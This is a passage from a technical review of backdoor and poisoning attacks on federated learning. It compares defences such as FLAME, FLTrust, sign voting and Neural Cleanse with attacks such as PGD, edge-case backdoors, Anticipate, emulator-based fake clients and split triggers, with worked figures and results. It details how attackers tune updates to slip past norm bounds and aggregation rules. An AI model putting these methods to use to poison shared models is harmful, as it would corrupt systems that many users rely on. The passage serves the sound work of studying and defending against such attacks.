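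In *FLAME* (2021), the server groups updates by the angles between them and removes those that point away from the main group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, *Hammer and Anvil*, 2025) and adds noise.

If seven of nine updates point in roughly the same direction and the other two are at right angles to them, FLAME drops those two. If one of the seven is also malicious, only FLAME's clipping and noise limit its effect.

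FLAME removes the updates whose directions differ most from the main group and clips the rest to the median length. Some malicious updates may remain, but FLAME needs less noise to counter them, which protects the model's accuracy. The main group is a useful guide only if most clients in the round are honest and their updates point in similar directions. If colluding attackers are the majority, they form the main group and also control the median length.

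### Comparison with trusted data

A server with some clean data can judge client updates against that data instead of against the majority. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset in every round to produce a reference update Δ₀. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and Δ₀, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server rescales all client updates to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

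If Δ₀ is (1, 0), an honest update of (3, 4) has a score of 0.6 and is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8). A malicious update of (−6, 8) has a cosine similarity of −0.6, so its score is zero, even if the attacker boosts it or sends a hundred copies. However, a malicious update of (8, 6) has a score of 0.8, higher than the honest one. FLTrust therefore assumes that the trusted data are clean and representative, and that a backdoor update points away from Δ₀. An attacker who can generate realistic training data may be able to bring its update closer to the direction of Δ₀.

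### Sign voting

Ozdayi and colleagues' own defence, the robust learning rate, lets clients vote on each parameter. The server counts how many updates would raise the parameter and how many would lower it. For parameter i and a threshold θ, the server learning rate is

ηᵢ = η if |Σ sign(Δₖ,ᵢ)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

When the clients' vote on whether to raise or lower a parameter is close, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. Suppose there are ten clients, the vote threshold θ is 4 and the learning rate η is 1. Two attackers each raise a parameter by 1, while four honest clients raise it by 0.1 and four lower it by 0.1. The average update is an increase of 0.2, but the vote is six to four. Its margin of 2 is below θ, so the server lowers the parameter by 0.2.

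Attackers can't gain votes by boosting an update, but each additional attacker adds one. With four attackers and six evenly divided honest clients, the margin reaches 4 and the malicious change goes through. The rule relies on attackers numbering well below θ and on honest clients agreeing on the parameters that matter for the main task. Where honest clients disagree for legitimate reasons, the server reverses useful changes too. This slows training, so Ozdayi and colleagues suggest switching the rule on only when the model has nearly converged.

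### Behaviour of the submitted models

In DeepSight, the server feeds random inputs to each client's model and to the global model, then compares their scores for each class. If two clients' models both give "1" three times the global model's score, the clients probably trained on similar data. The server also uses changes in the output layer to estimate how varied each client's training data were. It groups similar clients and rejects groups in which too many clients appear to have trained on unusually narrow data.

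This approach relies on attackers' training data being alike and less varied than honest clients' data. Attackers who mix in varied examples, real or generated, can weaken both signals, while an honest client with only a few kinds of image may look suspicious. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that the quantities statistical defences measure don't show whether an update contains a backdoor, so attackers can imitate honest values. The paper promotes a rival defence, but the FLTrust example above illustrates the same weakness.

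### Repair after training

A server can also try to remove a backdoor from the finished model. Fine-pruning runs clean images through the model and records how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons that stay almost inactive contribute little to the main task but may respond to the trigger, so the server removes them, starting with the least active. For example, if a neuron's average response is 0.01 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, pruning removes it even if the server has never seen the trigger. The server stops pruning before main-task accuracy falls too far, then trains the model further on clean data. An attacker can get around this by training the backdoor into neurons that the main task also uses.

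Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the server searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean images of other classes to that class. A backdoor lets a small trigger change the model's prediction, so the target class should need an unusually small change. Suppose the median change over ten classes is 100 pixels, the median absolute deviation from that value is 10, and the class "1" needs 9 pixels. The method divides the difference of 91 by 1.4826 × 10, which gives 6.1, well above its usual cutoff of 2. The server can then prune the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger, or retrain the model on images that carry it but have correct labels.

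This works best for a small patch that affects all images. A semantic trigger such as a green car may have no small equivalent. Wan and colleagues add that the search is slow when there are many classes, and that the trigger it finds may differ from the attacker's if the attacker's is complex.

Both methods require clean data, which federated learning normally keeps away from the server. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the server has 1–4% as much data as the clients, perhaps from public sources or volunteers. They argue that further training on this data removes a backdoor that changed the model only slightly. A stronger backdoor needs more training, which risks overwriting what the model learned from the clients.

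### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation leaves the server with only the sum of the updates, so it can't calculate Krum's distances, sort values for a trimmed mean or measure angles between clients. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes secure aggregation is not used. FLTrust and DeepSight have the same difficulty because they examine each client's update or model separately. Cryptographic methods could in principle do these calculations on hidden updates, but Pillutla and colleagues note that such methods are most efficient for linear functions such as weighted averages. The server can still compute a sign vote, because it is a sum, but can't check that each client has voted only once.

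RFA works with secure aggregation because each of its steps is a weighted average. The server sends out its current estimate, each client calculates its own weight from its distance to that estimate, and secure aggregation combines the results. Three such steps take three times as much communication as FedAvg. But the server has to trust clients to report the right weight. A client that claims a distance of 0.01 receives a weight of 100, whatever its real distance. Pillutla and colleagues therefore assume that attackers may falsify their data or their update beforehand, but do not cheat during aggregation.

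Repair methods work with secure aggregation because they need only the global model. A norm bound does too, because whether an update's norm is below M depends only on that update. Each client can therefore prove that its own update meets the bound, as in RoFL.

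## What a lone attacker can still do inside the bound

A norm bound limits how far one client can move the global model in a round. The attacker still chooses the direction of the move and the inputs to target, and it can send another malicious update whenever the server selects its client again. Researchers have built strong attacks using only these options, with one malicious client at a time and no data beyond its own. Collusion and generated data are worth using only if they achieve more than these attacks do under the same bound.

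### Projected gradient descent

The simplest way to stay within a norm bound is to train a backdoored model without restriction and then shorten the update, as the server's clipping would do anyway. This wastes much of the permitted norm because unrestricted training can end far from the global model wₜ, and moving only a short way from wₜ towards that endpoint may not produce a working backdoor.

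Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this. As described earlier, the attacker pulls its model w back whenever training takes it more than a distance δ from wₜ,

w ← wₜ + δ · (w − wₜ) / ‖w − wₜ‖₂

and continues training from there. If δ is 1 and training has changed two parameters by 3 and 4, the projection reduces the changes to 0.6 and 0.8. Up to here the result is the same as clipping. But further training may show that the first parameter matters more at this distance, and the attacker might end with changes of 0.8 and 0.6, which have the same length and a better backdoor.

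An attacker who plans to boost its update has to train within M/β, the limit derived earlier, while one who doesn't boost can use the whole distance M. Boosting changes what the attacker optimises, though it doesn't move the global model any farther. The averaged model lands close to the model that a boosting attacker trained. An attacker who doesn't boost trains a backdoor that works at distance M, but the server moves the global model only a fraction of the way there.

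### Edge-case backdoors

PGD makes better use of the update size the bound permits, and a well-chosen target needs a smaller update. The rare targets in Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, such as Southwest Airlines planes, come from *Attack of the Tails* by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020). *Attack of the Tails* defines a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input x has probability P(x) ≤ p among ordinary inputs, for some small p above zero. The definition excludes inputs with zero probability because a defender can detect those more easily. Edge-case inputs need no added patch, and the attacker can give them any label.

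Wang and colleagues built five such backdoors. One used the Southwest planes labelled as trucks. The others used 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records labelled as 1s, photos of people in traditional Cretan costume with an irrelevant label, favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative, and sentences about Athens with disparaging endings. To check that the Swedish digits were rare, they fitted a statistical model to a classifier's outputs on ordinary digits. The model assigned the Swedish digits a much lower probability than the ordinary ones.

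They also offer a theoretical reason why rare targets suit an attacker under a norm bound. It starts from adversarial examples, inputs that a small change pushes into the wrong class. Suppose a change of length less than ε is enough to push each of m target inputs into the attacker's class. Then, under certain conditions, changing the weights W of a single layer to some W′ produces the same errors on the unaltered inputs, with

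‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

Here ρ measures how distinct the examples are at that layer, and it is small if some are nearly alike. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 2, a change of 0.5 is enough for 100 targets, and a change of 1 is enough for 400. A companion result gives the minimum change needed, which grows as the target inputs become more like ordinary ones. A backdoor for ordinary 7s therefore needs a larger change than one for unusual 7s.

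The theorem applies, however, only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are ordinary and target examples combined. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that means more than 50,000 neurons. The proof also shows only that a backdoored model exists nearby, and an attacker still has to find it.

The experiments are stronger evidence. The CIFAR-10 test had 200 clients, with ten in each round and one attacker in every tenth round, which corresponds to an attacker share of about 1%. With carefully tuned limits, PGD got the backdoor past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, with or without the boost. Krum sometimes helped the attacker because it applies only one update. If that update is malicious, the attacker's model replaces the global one without any boost.

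Attackers who only poisoned their data and otherwise trained normally got past norm clipping and RFA by adding a little of the backdoor with each update. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum rejected their updates because unconstrained training on poisoned data had moved the model too far. On the tweets, Krum still rejected them, but Multi-Krum accepted them.

The attack depends on honest clients lacking the same rare inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave half of the edge-case examples, correctly labelled, to about 2% of the honest clients, the backdoor became weaker but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when about 5% of honest clients held nine-tenths of the examples. They also varied the attack frequency from one attacker every round to one every hundred rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer, but even rare ones gradually planted the backdoor if training went on long enough.

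Defending against such attacks can harm honest users with unusual data. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never used any of their updates. In another, an honest client held 588 pictures of planes from WOW, an Icelandic airline. Krum kept the backdoor weak, but the final model couldn't classify the WOW planes. Adding noise to the model also weakened the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary ones.

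### Anticipating honest training

A lone attacker in a large population has to wait between attacks, and honest training erodes the backdoor in the meantime. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) examined which honest data cause this erosion. They planted a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one kind of image at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other car images and faded sooner when they removed the bird images. Removing other classes made almost no difference. The honest clients' car images resemble the triggered images but carry the correct label, so training on them undoes the backdoor, while their bird images reinforce the attacker's label.

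The Anticipate attack of Wen and colleagues takes this erosion into account when the attacker computes its update. Their baseline for comparison is an attacker who looks no further than the present. It holds backdoor examples D_b and ordinary examples D_c, searches for the model w that minimises

L_adv(D_b, w) + L(D_c, w)

and scales the update up to the bound. L_adv is the error on the backdoor task and L the error on the main task.

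Wen and colleagues treat this baseline as also covering the distributed backdoor attack that Xie, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2019, in which several clients each train on one piece of a trigger. In Wen and colleagues' setting, the attacker never controls more than one client in a round, so no other client can supply the remaining pieces at the same time. The distributed attack then reduces to the baseline, in which one client trains on backdoor examples and scales its update. The comparison therefore doesn't test Anticipate against a group of attackers with a split trigger.

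Anticipate judges a malicious model by its effect on later global models. Suppose the attacker submits w_mal, and the other n − 1 clients in the round submit v₁ to vₙ₋₁. The next global model is

w₁ = (w_mal + v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁) / n

Honest clients then train w₁ into w₂, w₂ into w₃ and so on. The attacker looks for the w_mal that minimises the total error over the next k models:

Σ [L_adv(D_b, wᵢ) + L(D_c, wᵢ)], summed from i = 1 to k

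Each wᵢ depends on w_mal through all the training between them, and the attacker differentiates through all of that training to find out how to change w_mal.

A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the backdoor's strength is the sum of the changes to two parameters, and the bound limits the combined length of those changes to 1. Each round, honest training halves the first change but removes only 5% of the second. The baseline attacker changes both parameters equally, by 0.71, which gives a strength of 1.41 at first and 0.57 after five rounds. An attacker who maximises the total strength over those five rounds changes the first parameter by 0.22 and the second by 0.98. This backdoor starts weaker, at 1.20, but still has a strength of 0.76 after five rounds, so the next attack starts from a stronger backdoor.

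A real attacker can't see the other clients' data, so it simulates them with random batches of its own data, and it simulates fewer clients than take part. For CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues looked nine steps ahead (k = 9). Looking further ahead planted the backdoor faster, but of the values they tried, up to 11, k = 9 gave the highest accuracy at the end of training. The simulation takes much longer than the baseline attack, but they argue that ordinary mobile network delays would hide the extra time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, regard extra computation as a real handicap because servers leave out clients that respond too slowly.

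### Results when the server selects clients at random

The main experiments ran for 2,000 rounds with norm bounding and ten clients per round. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, or 50 for Reddit. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a patch that made the model answer "ship". On Reddit comments, the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, the backdoor was the one about Yorgos Lanthimos. The table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs and over the rounds after either the first or the last attack.

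| Task | Baseline, after first attack | Anticipate, after first attack | Baseline, after last attack | Anticipate, after last attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clients' data differ (non-IID) | 47.38 | 65.76 | 47.55 | 73.75 |
| CIFAR-10, random split (IID) | 57.05 | 72.28 | 59.41 | 80.61 |
| Reddit | 14.04 | 36.76 | 10.97 | 31.26 |
| Sentiment140 | 37.85 | 50.50 | 26.88 | 29.93 |

On non-IID CIFAR-10, Anticipate gained 26 percentage points over the baseline after the last attack. The gain was only about four points when the attacker instead took part in consecutive rounds, as one would expect if the method mainly helps the backdoor survive gaps between attacks. On Sentiment140, most of the early advantage disappeared once the attacks stopped. The target was already rare there, so honest clients may have had little to erase in either case.

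The attacker in these results is alone only in that no two malicious clients take part in the same round. Taking part in 100 of 500 rounds, with ten clients per round, corresponds to controlling 2% of all clients, or two of the 100 on CIFAR-10 and 20 of the 1,000 on Sentiment140. On CIFAR-10, 100 attacks were no longer enough once rounds had more than 20 clients.

Wen and colleagues also compared Anticipate with Neurotoxin, an attack that tries to make a backdoor last by changing only parameters that honest clients rarely update. Neurotoxin normally identifies these parameters from the previous round's changes. A randomly selected attacker usually hasn't seen that round, so the researchers used the attacker's own clean data instead. Neurotoxin's backdoor then outlasted the baseline's but took longer to plant, and it did worse overall than Anticipate. Combining the two attacks slowed Anticipate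 down without improving the final result.

### Less data, and other defences

An attacker using Anticipate needs ordinary data to imitate the other clients. Wen and colleagues varied the amount on non-IID CIFAR-10, giving the attacker 100, 300, 500 or 700 images while honest clients held 500 each. More data made the backdoor more robust, but 100 images were enough for a strong attack.

They also tested an attacker who had no data for the simulation and used random noise in place of the other clients' images, but this didn't work well. The attacker still had 500 real images to turn into backdoor examples, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker can plant a backdoor without any real images.

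Anticipate targets norm bounding specifically, and other defences worked better against it. Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were very effective against both Anticipate and the baseline, but they noticeably reduced main-task accuracy. The trimmed mean reduced accuracy less. The attack still worked against it, but the backdoor faded sooner. Wen and colleagues suggest that companies have been slow to adopt such defences because of the loss of accuracy. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer Krum or a similar rule.

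Krum's success here is consistent with its failure in *Attack of the Tails*, because Wang and colleagues tuned the length of their malicious updates to get past the defences and Wen and colleagues didn't try to do this.

### Later tests

A revised version of *RoFL* includes Anticipate among its attacks, with less alarming results. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests on common targets, three bound-aware attacks (PGD, Neurotoxin and Anticipate) failed, and under a suitable bound their backdoor accuracies differed by less than ten per cent. These results probably differ from Anticipate's original ones largely because the common targets carried no patch and the CIFAR-10 rounds had 40 clients instead of ten.

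Anticipate's backdoor also fades when there is no defence. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, a 2023 paper that proposes a rival attack, reports that Anticipate and Neurotoxin both reached nearly 100% backdoor accuracy under plain FedAvg while the attack lasted. By round 300, both had fallen below 40%, compared with 80% for the rival.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) ran edge-case attacks against many defences under one protocol. A tenth of the clients were malicious and the server selected clients at random, so each round had an average of one attacker on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. These conditions are easier for the attacker than those above. *Defending the Edge*, also from 2025, tested some of the same defences on CIFAR-10 with similar data on every client. The table shows edge-case backdoor accuracy in per cent, with the first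 two columns of figures taken from *BackFed* and the last from *Defending the Edge*.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clients' data differ | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10, clients' data similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| Norm bounding | 46.8 | 93.8 | not tested |
| Krum | 32.5 | 96.5 | not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 35.4 | not tested | 84.3 |
| RFA | 54.0 | 96.5 | not tested |
| FoolsGold | 14.5 | 95.0 | 74.1 |
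| FLAME | 58.0 | not tested | 13.8 |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Norm bounding had almost no effect on these repeated attacks. But it worked against a single round of boosted updates with a patch trigger, cutting backdoor accuracy from 99.4% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on the handwriting task. This supports Lycklama and colleagues' earlier finding that a bound stops sudden attacks but does little against slow attacks on rare inputs.

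The other defences are harder to rank. FLAME did well when honest clients had similar data and badly when they didn't, which fits its reliance on a main group of updates that point the same way. In the CIFAR-10 test with differing data, it caught only 7% of the malicious updates. Multi-Krum shows the opposite pattern, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. The robust learning rate has the lowest backdoor accuracy throughout, but in *Defending the Edge* it reduced main-task accuracy from 88% to 78%. In the other CIFAR-10 test, its 2.8% is an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and backdoor accuracy had reached 100% at some point.

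Dao and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's durability depends on whether the malicious clients train on the same dataset. When their datasets differ, the attackers change different parameters, and more of these overlap with the ones honest clients update. They add that the original Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which may have made the attack look better than it was.

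Chen and colleagues question the attack schedules behind many older results. If a server draws a tenth of its clients at random in each round, the chance that a given client appears in five particular consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. When they re-ran representative poisoning attacks with realistic participation and devices of differing speed, the attacks' performance became less stable and varied more between datasets. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong either lost their effect or visibly harmed the main task.

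How many times an attacker acts can also matter more than how many clients it controls. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested this with boosted updates and patch triggers on image classifiers. A single attacker who injected the backdoor four times had an attack success rate within 6.1 percentage points of that of four attackers. A fair test of collusion therefore has to give the lone attacker as many malicious updates as the group.

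## How influence grows with the number of attackers

A group of attackers has two advantages over a lone attacker. The server selects members of the group more often, so the group sends more malicious updates over the course of training. When the server selects several members for the same round, each can send an update with the largest norm the bound allows.

### What the bound allows a group

A single clipped update moves the model by at most ηM/n when all n clients have equal weight. If m of them are attackers, the length of their joint contribution is

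‖(η/n) · (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ)‖₂ ≤ (η/n) · (‖Δ₁‖₂ + … + ‖Δₘ‖₂) ≤ ηmM/n

The first step holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. Attackers reach the limit only if they all send updates of length M in the same direction.

With M = 3, n = 30 and η = 1, the limit is 0.1 for one attacker, 0.4 for four and 1 for ten. Two attackers could reach 0.2, but if their updates were at right angles, they would move the model by only 0.14.

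A group can complete a model replacement in one round only if the distance between the current model and the backdoored one is within this limit. In the one-parameter example from earlier sections, the backdoored value is 0.6 above the current one, so the attackers have to send a total of 18. Four attackers can send 12, so the parameter ends the round at 2.41, compared with 2.11 for one attacker. Six can send the full 18, and the parameter reaches 2.61, as it would with no bound.

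This caps the attackers' influence, but whether the backdoor works also depends on how far the honest updates move the model. They move it further when their directions match more closely. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found honest updates to be similar only in the first rounds and nearly at right angles to one another later. Suppose 26 honest clients each send an update of length 2. If all the updates point the same way, they move the model by 1.73. If they are all at right angles, they move it by 2√26/30, or about 0.34, which is less than the 0.4 that four coordinated attackers can manage but more than a lone attacker's 0.1.

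Even so, a smaller push can win if the backdoor targets rare inputs, because the honest updates may not contradict it.

### How many attackers take part in a round

An attacker who controls many clients still has to wait for the server to select them. If the server draws 30 clients at random from a large population and 1% of the population is malicious, a round contains 0.3 malicious clients on average. About 74% of rounds (0.99³⁰) contain none, 22% contain one and 4% contain two or more. Only about one round in 4,500 contains four or more. If 20% of the population is malicious, the average is six, and 88% of rounds contain at least four.

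Drawing more clients per round doesn't change the average influence. If p is the attacker share, a round contains pn attackers on average, so their average limit is

η · (pn) · M/n = ηpM

The average limit on how far attackers can push the model per round does not depend on the number of clients in the round. With M = 3 and η = 1, it is 0.03 for a 1% share of attackers and 0.6 for a 20% share. Larger rounds make the attack steadier. With 1,000 clients per round, a 1% share means about ten attackers in a typical round, who can push the model by about 0.03. With 30 clients per round, the same share puts attackers in only about one round in four. They can usually push the model by 0.1 in those rounds, but the rounds without attackers give honest training time to erode the backdoor.

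### Backdoor tests with more attackers

Sun and colleagues compared attacker shares of 3.3% and 0.33% on handwritten digits, without a norm bound and with a bound of 10, which is loose for this task. In both cases, the backdoor's success depended largely on the attacker share. They conclude that attacks get weaker once the share falls below 1%, although they tested only one value above 1% and one below.

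On the fixed schedule, the larger share meant that only one attacker took part in every round instead of every tenth. The result therefore shows the benefit of attacking more often, but not of several attackers acting at the same time. Random selection did put several attackers in some rounds, with similar results.

Lycklama and colleagues varied the number of attackers within a round. The attackers took part in every round, used the Anticipate attack and split the boosted update evenly among themselves. The server used the median-based bound, and the targets were the common ones (ordinary 7s and green cars). On the digits, the backdoor's success rate stayed close to zero with up to two attackers among 30 clients but exceeded 50% with eight. On CIFAR-10, it stayed low with up to two attackers among 40 clients and exceeded 50% with 20.

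A bound that stops one attacker can therefore fail against a group, even when the backdoor contradicts honest clients' data. But the groups were large, and an attacker who relies on random selection would need about 27% of all clients to average eight attackers in a round of 30. In the digits dataset, that is roughly 900 people.

Larger groups also depended less on manipulating their updates. Attackers who trained normally on mislabelled data achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of those who crafted their updates. This fits the formula, since ordinary updates from eight attackers already make up more than a quarter of the average when they point in a similar direction.

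Li and colleagues report a starker contrast on CIFAR-10 with norm clipping. They compared an attacker share of 20%, which is common in academic experiments, with 1%, which they regard as closer to industrial practice. They tested model replacement and 3DFed, a 2023 attack with separate components for evading different kinds of defence.

| Attack under norm clipping | ASR, 20% attackers | ASR, 1% attackers | Main-task accuracy, 20% | Main-task accuracy, 1% |
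|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 97.93% | 0.53% | 90.07% | 90.64% |
| 3DFed | 98.71% | 0.52% | 90.14% | 90.36% |

In this test, the server draws 20 of the 100 clients in each round. If 20% of clients are attackers, an average round includes four, which can together move the model by at most 0.2M (for η = 1). If 1% are attackers, the single attacker takes part in one round in five and can move the model by at most 0.05M when it does. Averaged over all rounds, the limit is twenty times higher with 20% attackers, because attacks are more frequent and involve more attackers per round. The test doesn't separate these two effects.

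The ASR figures at 1% also look too low. Li and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 model had an ASR of 8.77% before any attack, because they counted images that already belonged to the target class. An attack that failed completely should score about the same, and they don't explain how the score fell to about 0.5%. They may have counted differently in the two cases. The conclusion still holds, because even a true value of 9% would mean that both attacks failed, but the exact size of the drop isn't reliable.

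### How many clients could an attacker control?

The real danger shown by these experiments depends on whether anyone could control 20% of the clients, or even 1%. Sun, Lycklama, Li and their colleagues all study backdoors, but most of the argument about what share an attacker could realistically control comes from research on general sabotage, in which the attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs.

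Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that, in large populations of devices, attackers could realistically compromise 0.1% or less if they can only change the data on a device, and 0.01% or less if they take over the device and write the update themselves. They based these estimates on surveys of production systems and discussions among experts. For Gboard, which has a billion installations, these shares would be at most a million devices and 100,000 devices, respectively.

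A phone costs about $25 by one estimate, so 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to gain full control of each phone's operating system, evade anti-malware services and employ engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Renting a large botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or hiding code in a popular app would remove the need to buy phones, but the other work would remain. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that attackers with this access could instead commit bank fraud or spread ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably tamper with the server too.

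In sabotage experiments, attackers who wrote their own updates lowered the accuracy of an undefended handwriting model from 83.4% to 73.4% when they made up 0.01% of participants. With a robust defence, even 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding protected the model as well as more complicated defences did.

The cost estimates apply equally to backdoors, because taking over a phone costs the same whatever the attacker does with it. The accuracy results apply less readily, because spoiling the whole model means overcoming honest training on every kind of input. A share of compromised phones too small to do that could still be enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs.

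### Creating clients instead of hijacking them

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, accept that hijacking many phones is too expensive but argue that attackers need not be rare. An attacker can use a free Android emulator, a program that reproduces a phone in software, to run many fake phones on one computer and control them completely. These fake clients have no real training data, only the global model that the server sends them.

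Their attack, MPAF, needs nothing else. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

λ(w′ − wₜ)

with a large scaling factor λ, by default one million. This is the model replacement formula with a useless model in place of the backdoored one. Cao and Gong suggest that a backdoored w′ might plant a backdoor in the same way, but they leave this to future work.

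They tested MPAF with 1,000 genuine clients. Under FedAvg, ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. On a task that involves classifying shoppers by their purchases, the trimmed mean limited the damage, but 100 fake clients still lowered accuracy by 32% and 250 lowered it by 49%. (Cao and Gong call these 10% and 25% fake clients because they compare them with the number of genuine clients. As shares of all clients, they are 9% and 20%.)

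Norm bounding did not fully restore the model's accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with 100 fake clients, the server clipped the updates and then took their trimmed mean. Accuracy peaked at 0.68, with a bound of about 100, compared with 0.85 without an attack or a bound. Tighter bounds weakened the attack but also prevented honest clients from training a good model. When the server used plain averaging instead of the trimmed mean, accuracy stayed close to that of random guessing.

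The ηmM/n limit helps explain this. Cao and Gong use a server learning rate of 0.01, and all 1,100 clients take part in every round. With M = 100, the fake clients can move an averaged model by only about 0.09 per round, but this can add up to 18 over 200 rounds because they always pull towards the same w′. Cao and Gong suspect that two simpler attacks did worse because their updates changed direction between rounds and partly cancelled out.

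Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compare the two kinds of attacker, again for sabotage. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app and therefore useful data. An attacker who needs 100 clients with real data must buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100. These illustrative figures leave out the engineering work that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe.

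With a norm bound of 0.5 and an attacker share of 10% on CIFAR-10, the model's best accuracy during training was 52.5% with 112 fake clients and 41.7% with 100 hijacked ones. The hijacked clients' real data made the attack stronger, but it cost about 90 times as much. Results for mixed groups were in between. In one, the attacker used data from five hijacked clients to generate more for 106 fake ones, which lowered accuracy to 44.8% at a cost of $500.

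Mozaffari and colleagues agree that large numbers of these fake clients couldn't get into Gboard or Siri. They see more danger in apps built on third-party code, social networks that already have many fake accounts, and networks of poorly secured devices such as traffic cameras and routers.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that large groups of hijacked devices or fake clients are practical. In a system with a million clients, controlling 20% would mean hijacking 200,000 devices. For the usual coordinated attacks, these devices would have to exchange information and agree on their updates, probably through a central command server. Firewalls might detect the traffic, devices would drop in and out unpredictably, and losing the command server could end the whole attack. Fake clients avoid these problems but may fail the system's client verification checks.

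Their alternative is malware that needs no communication between infected devices. Each copy computes its own malicious update from local data and the global models it has received. Mouri and colleagues report that this sabotage attack got past eight defences. However, the malware still has to infect enough devices.

Attackers don't need to communicate to reach the norm-bound limit either. If all copies of the malware train on the same trigger and target class, their updates may point in roughly the same direction. Attackers who can't communicate don't know how many of them are in a round, so they can't divide a boosted update evenly. Under a tight bound this hardly matters, because each can send an update of length M.

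### Keeping fake clients out

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already blocks fake clients. They argue that if someone could operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its checks before deploying federated learning.

One such check is remote attestation, in which a device uses a key protected by its hardware to sign a statement about the software it is running. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's production system, where clients are anonymous and the server relies on Android's attestation to help ensure that only genuine devices and apps take part. The paper claims only "some protection" against poisoned data from compromised devices. An emulator should fail the check because it lacks a genuine phone's key, but a real phone running the real app can pass even if its owner has given it false data.

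Attestation makes fake clients more expensive because each one needs a real device. To reach a share p of all clients in a system with N genuine ones, an attacker has to add pN/(1 − p) identities. For an app with a million users, a 20% share takes 250,000 identities. These would cost very little on emulators, but $6.25 million at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per phone. For an app with 10,000 users, the same share takes 2,500 phones, which would cost $62,500, so attestation protects a small app much less than a large one.

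A stricter system could also check how the client trained. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, describe Sentinel, which runs a recorder in a protected part of the device's processor. The recorder logs the training program's steps and tracks the data, settings, gradients and model parameters. It then signs the log, the update and a fresh number from the server together, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server discards the update if the log shows, for instance, that the parameters changed outside the normal training step. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers and report little extra running time or memory use.

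This should stop an attacker from boosting its update, but Sentinel is designed for attackers who break in remotely through software flaws, and it doesn't directly defend against someone with physical access to the device or its sensors. It can check that the training program left the loaded data unchanged, but not that the labels were correct when loaded. An attacker who owns the phone could still mislabel examples beforehand and then train on them as instructed. Lycklama and colleagues found this kind of attack effective for large groups of attackers and rare targets.

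In cross-silo learning, the organiser can check each institution's identity. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested such an identity check against Sybils in a sabotage experiment. Some of the Sybils trained on real records with inverted labels. Norm clipping couldn't distinguish their updates from honest ones, because both came from the same training procedure. The identity check rejected every Sybil, and the model's AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack.

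The gate gave no protection against genuine members who turned malicious. When the largest client inverted its labels, the AUC was 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs but fell to 0.480 in a third. When the two largest clients did so, it was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Because FedAvg weights clients by the size of their data, the number of attackers is a poor measure of their influence. Under a norm bound, attackers can move the model in one round by at most ηM times their combined share of the training examples. A single hospital with 30% of the records could therefore move it as far as nine attackers among 30 equally weighted clients.

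## Splitting one trigger among several attackers

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), attackers cut a trigger into pieces and each trains on one piece. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) reported in *DBA* that four attackers with a piece each planted a stronger and longer-lasting backdoor than one attacker with the complete trigger. Many later attacks build on this result, and surveys such as that of Nguyen and colleagues repeat it. But four attackers also send more malicious updates than one, which helps a backdoor whatever its trigger looks like. Isolating the effect of splitting requires a comparison with four attackers who all use the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several clients and found that none made this comparison, so they ran it themselves.

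### The four-piece trigger

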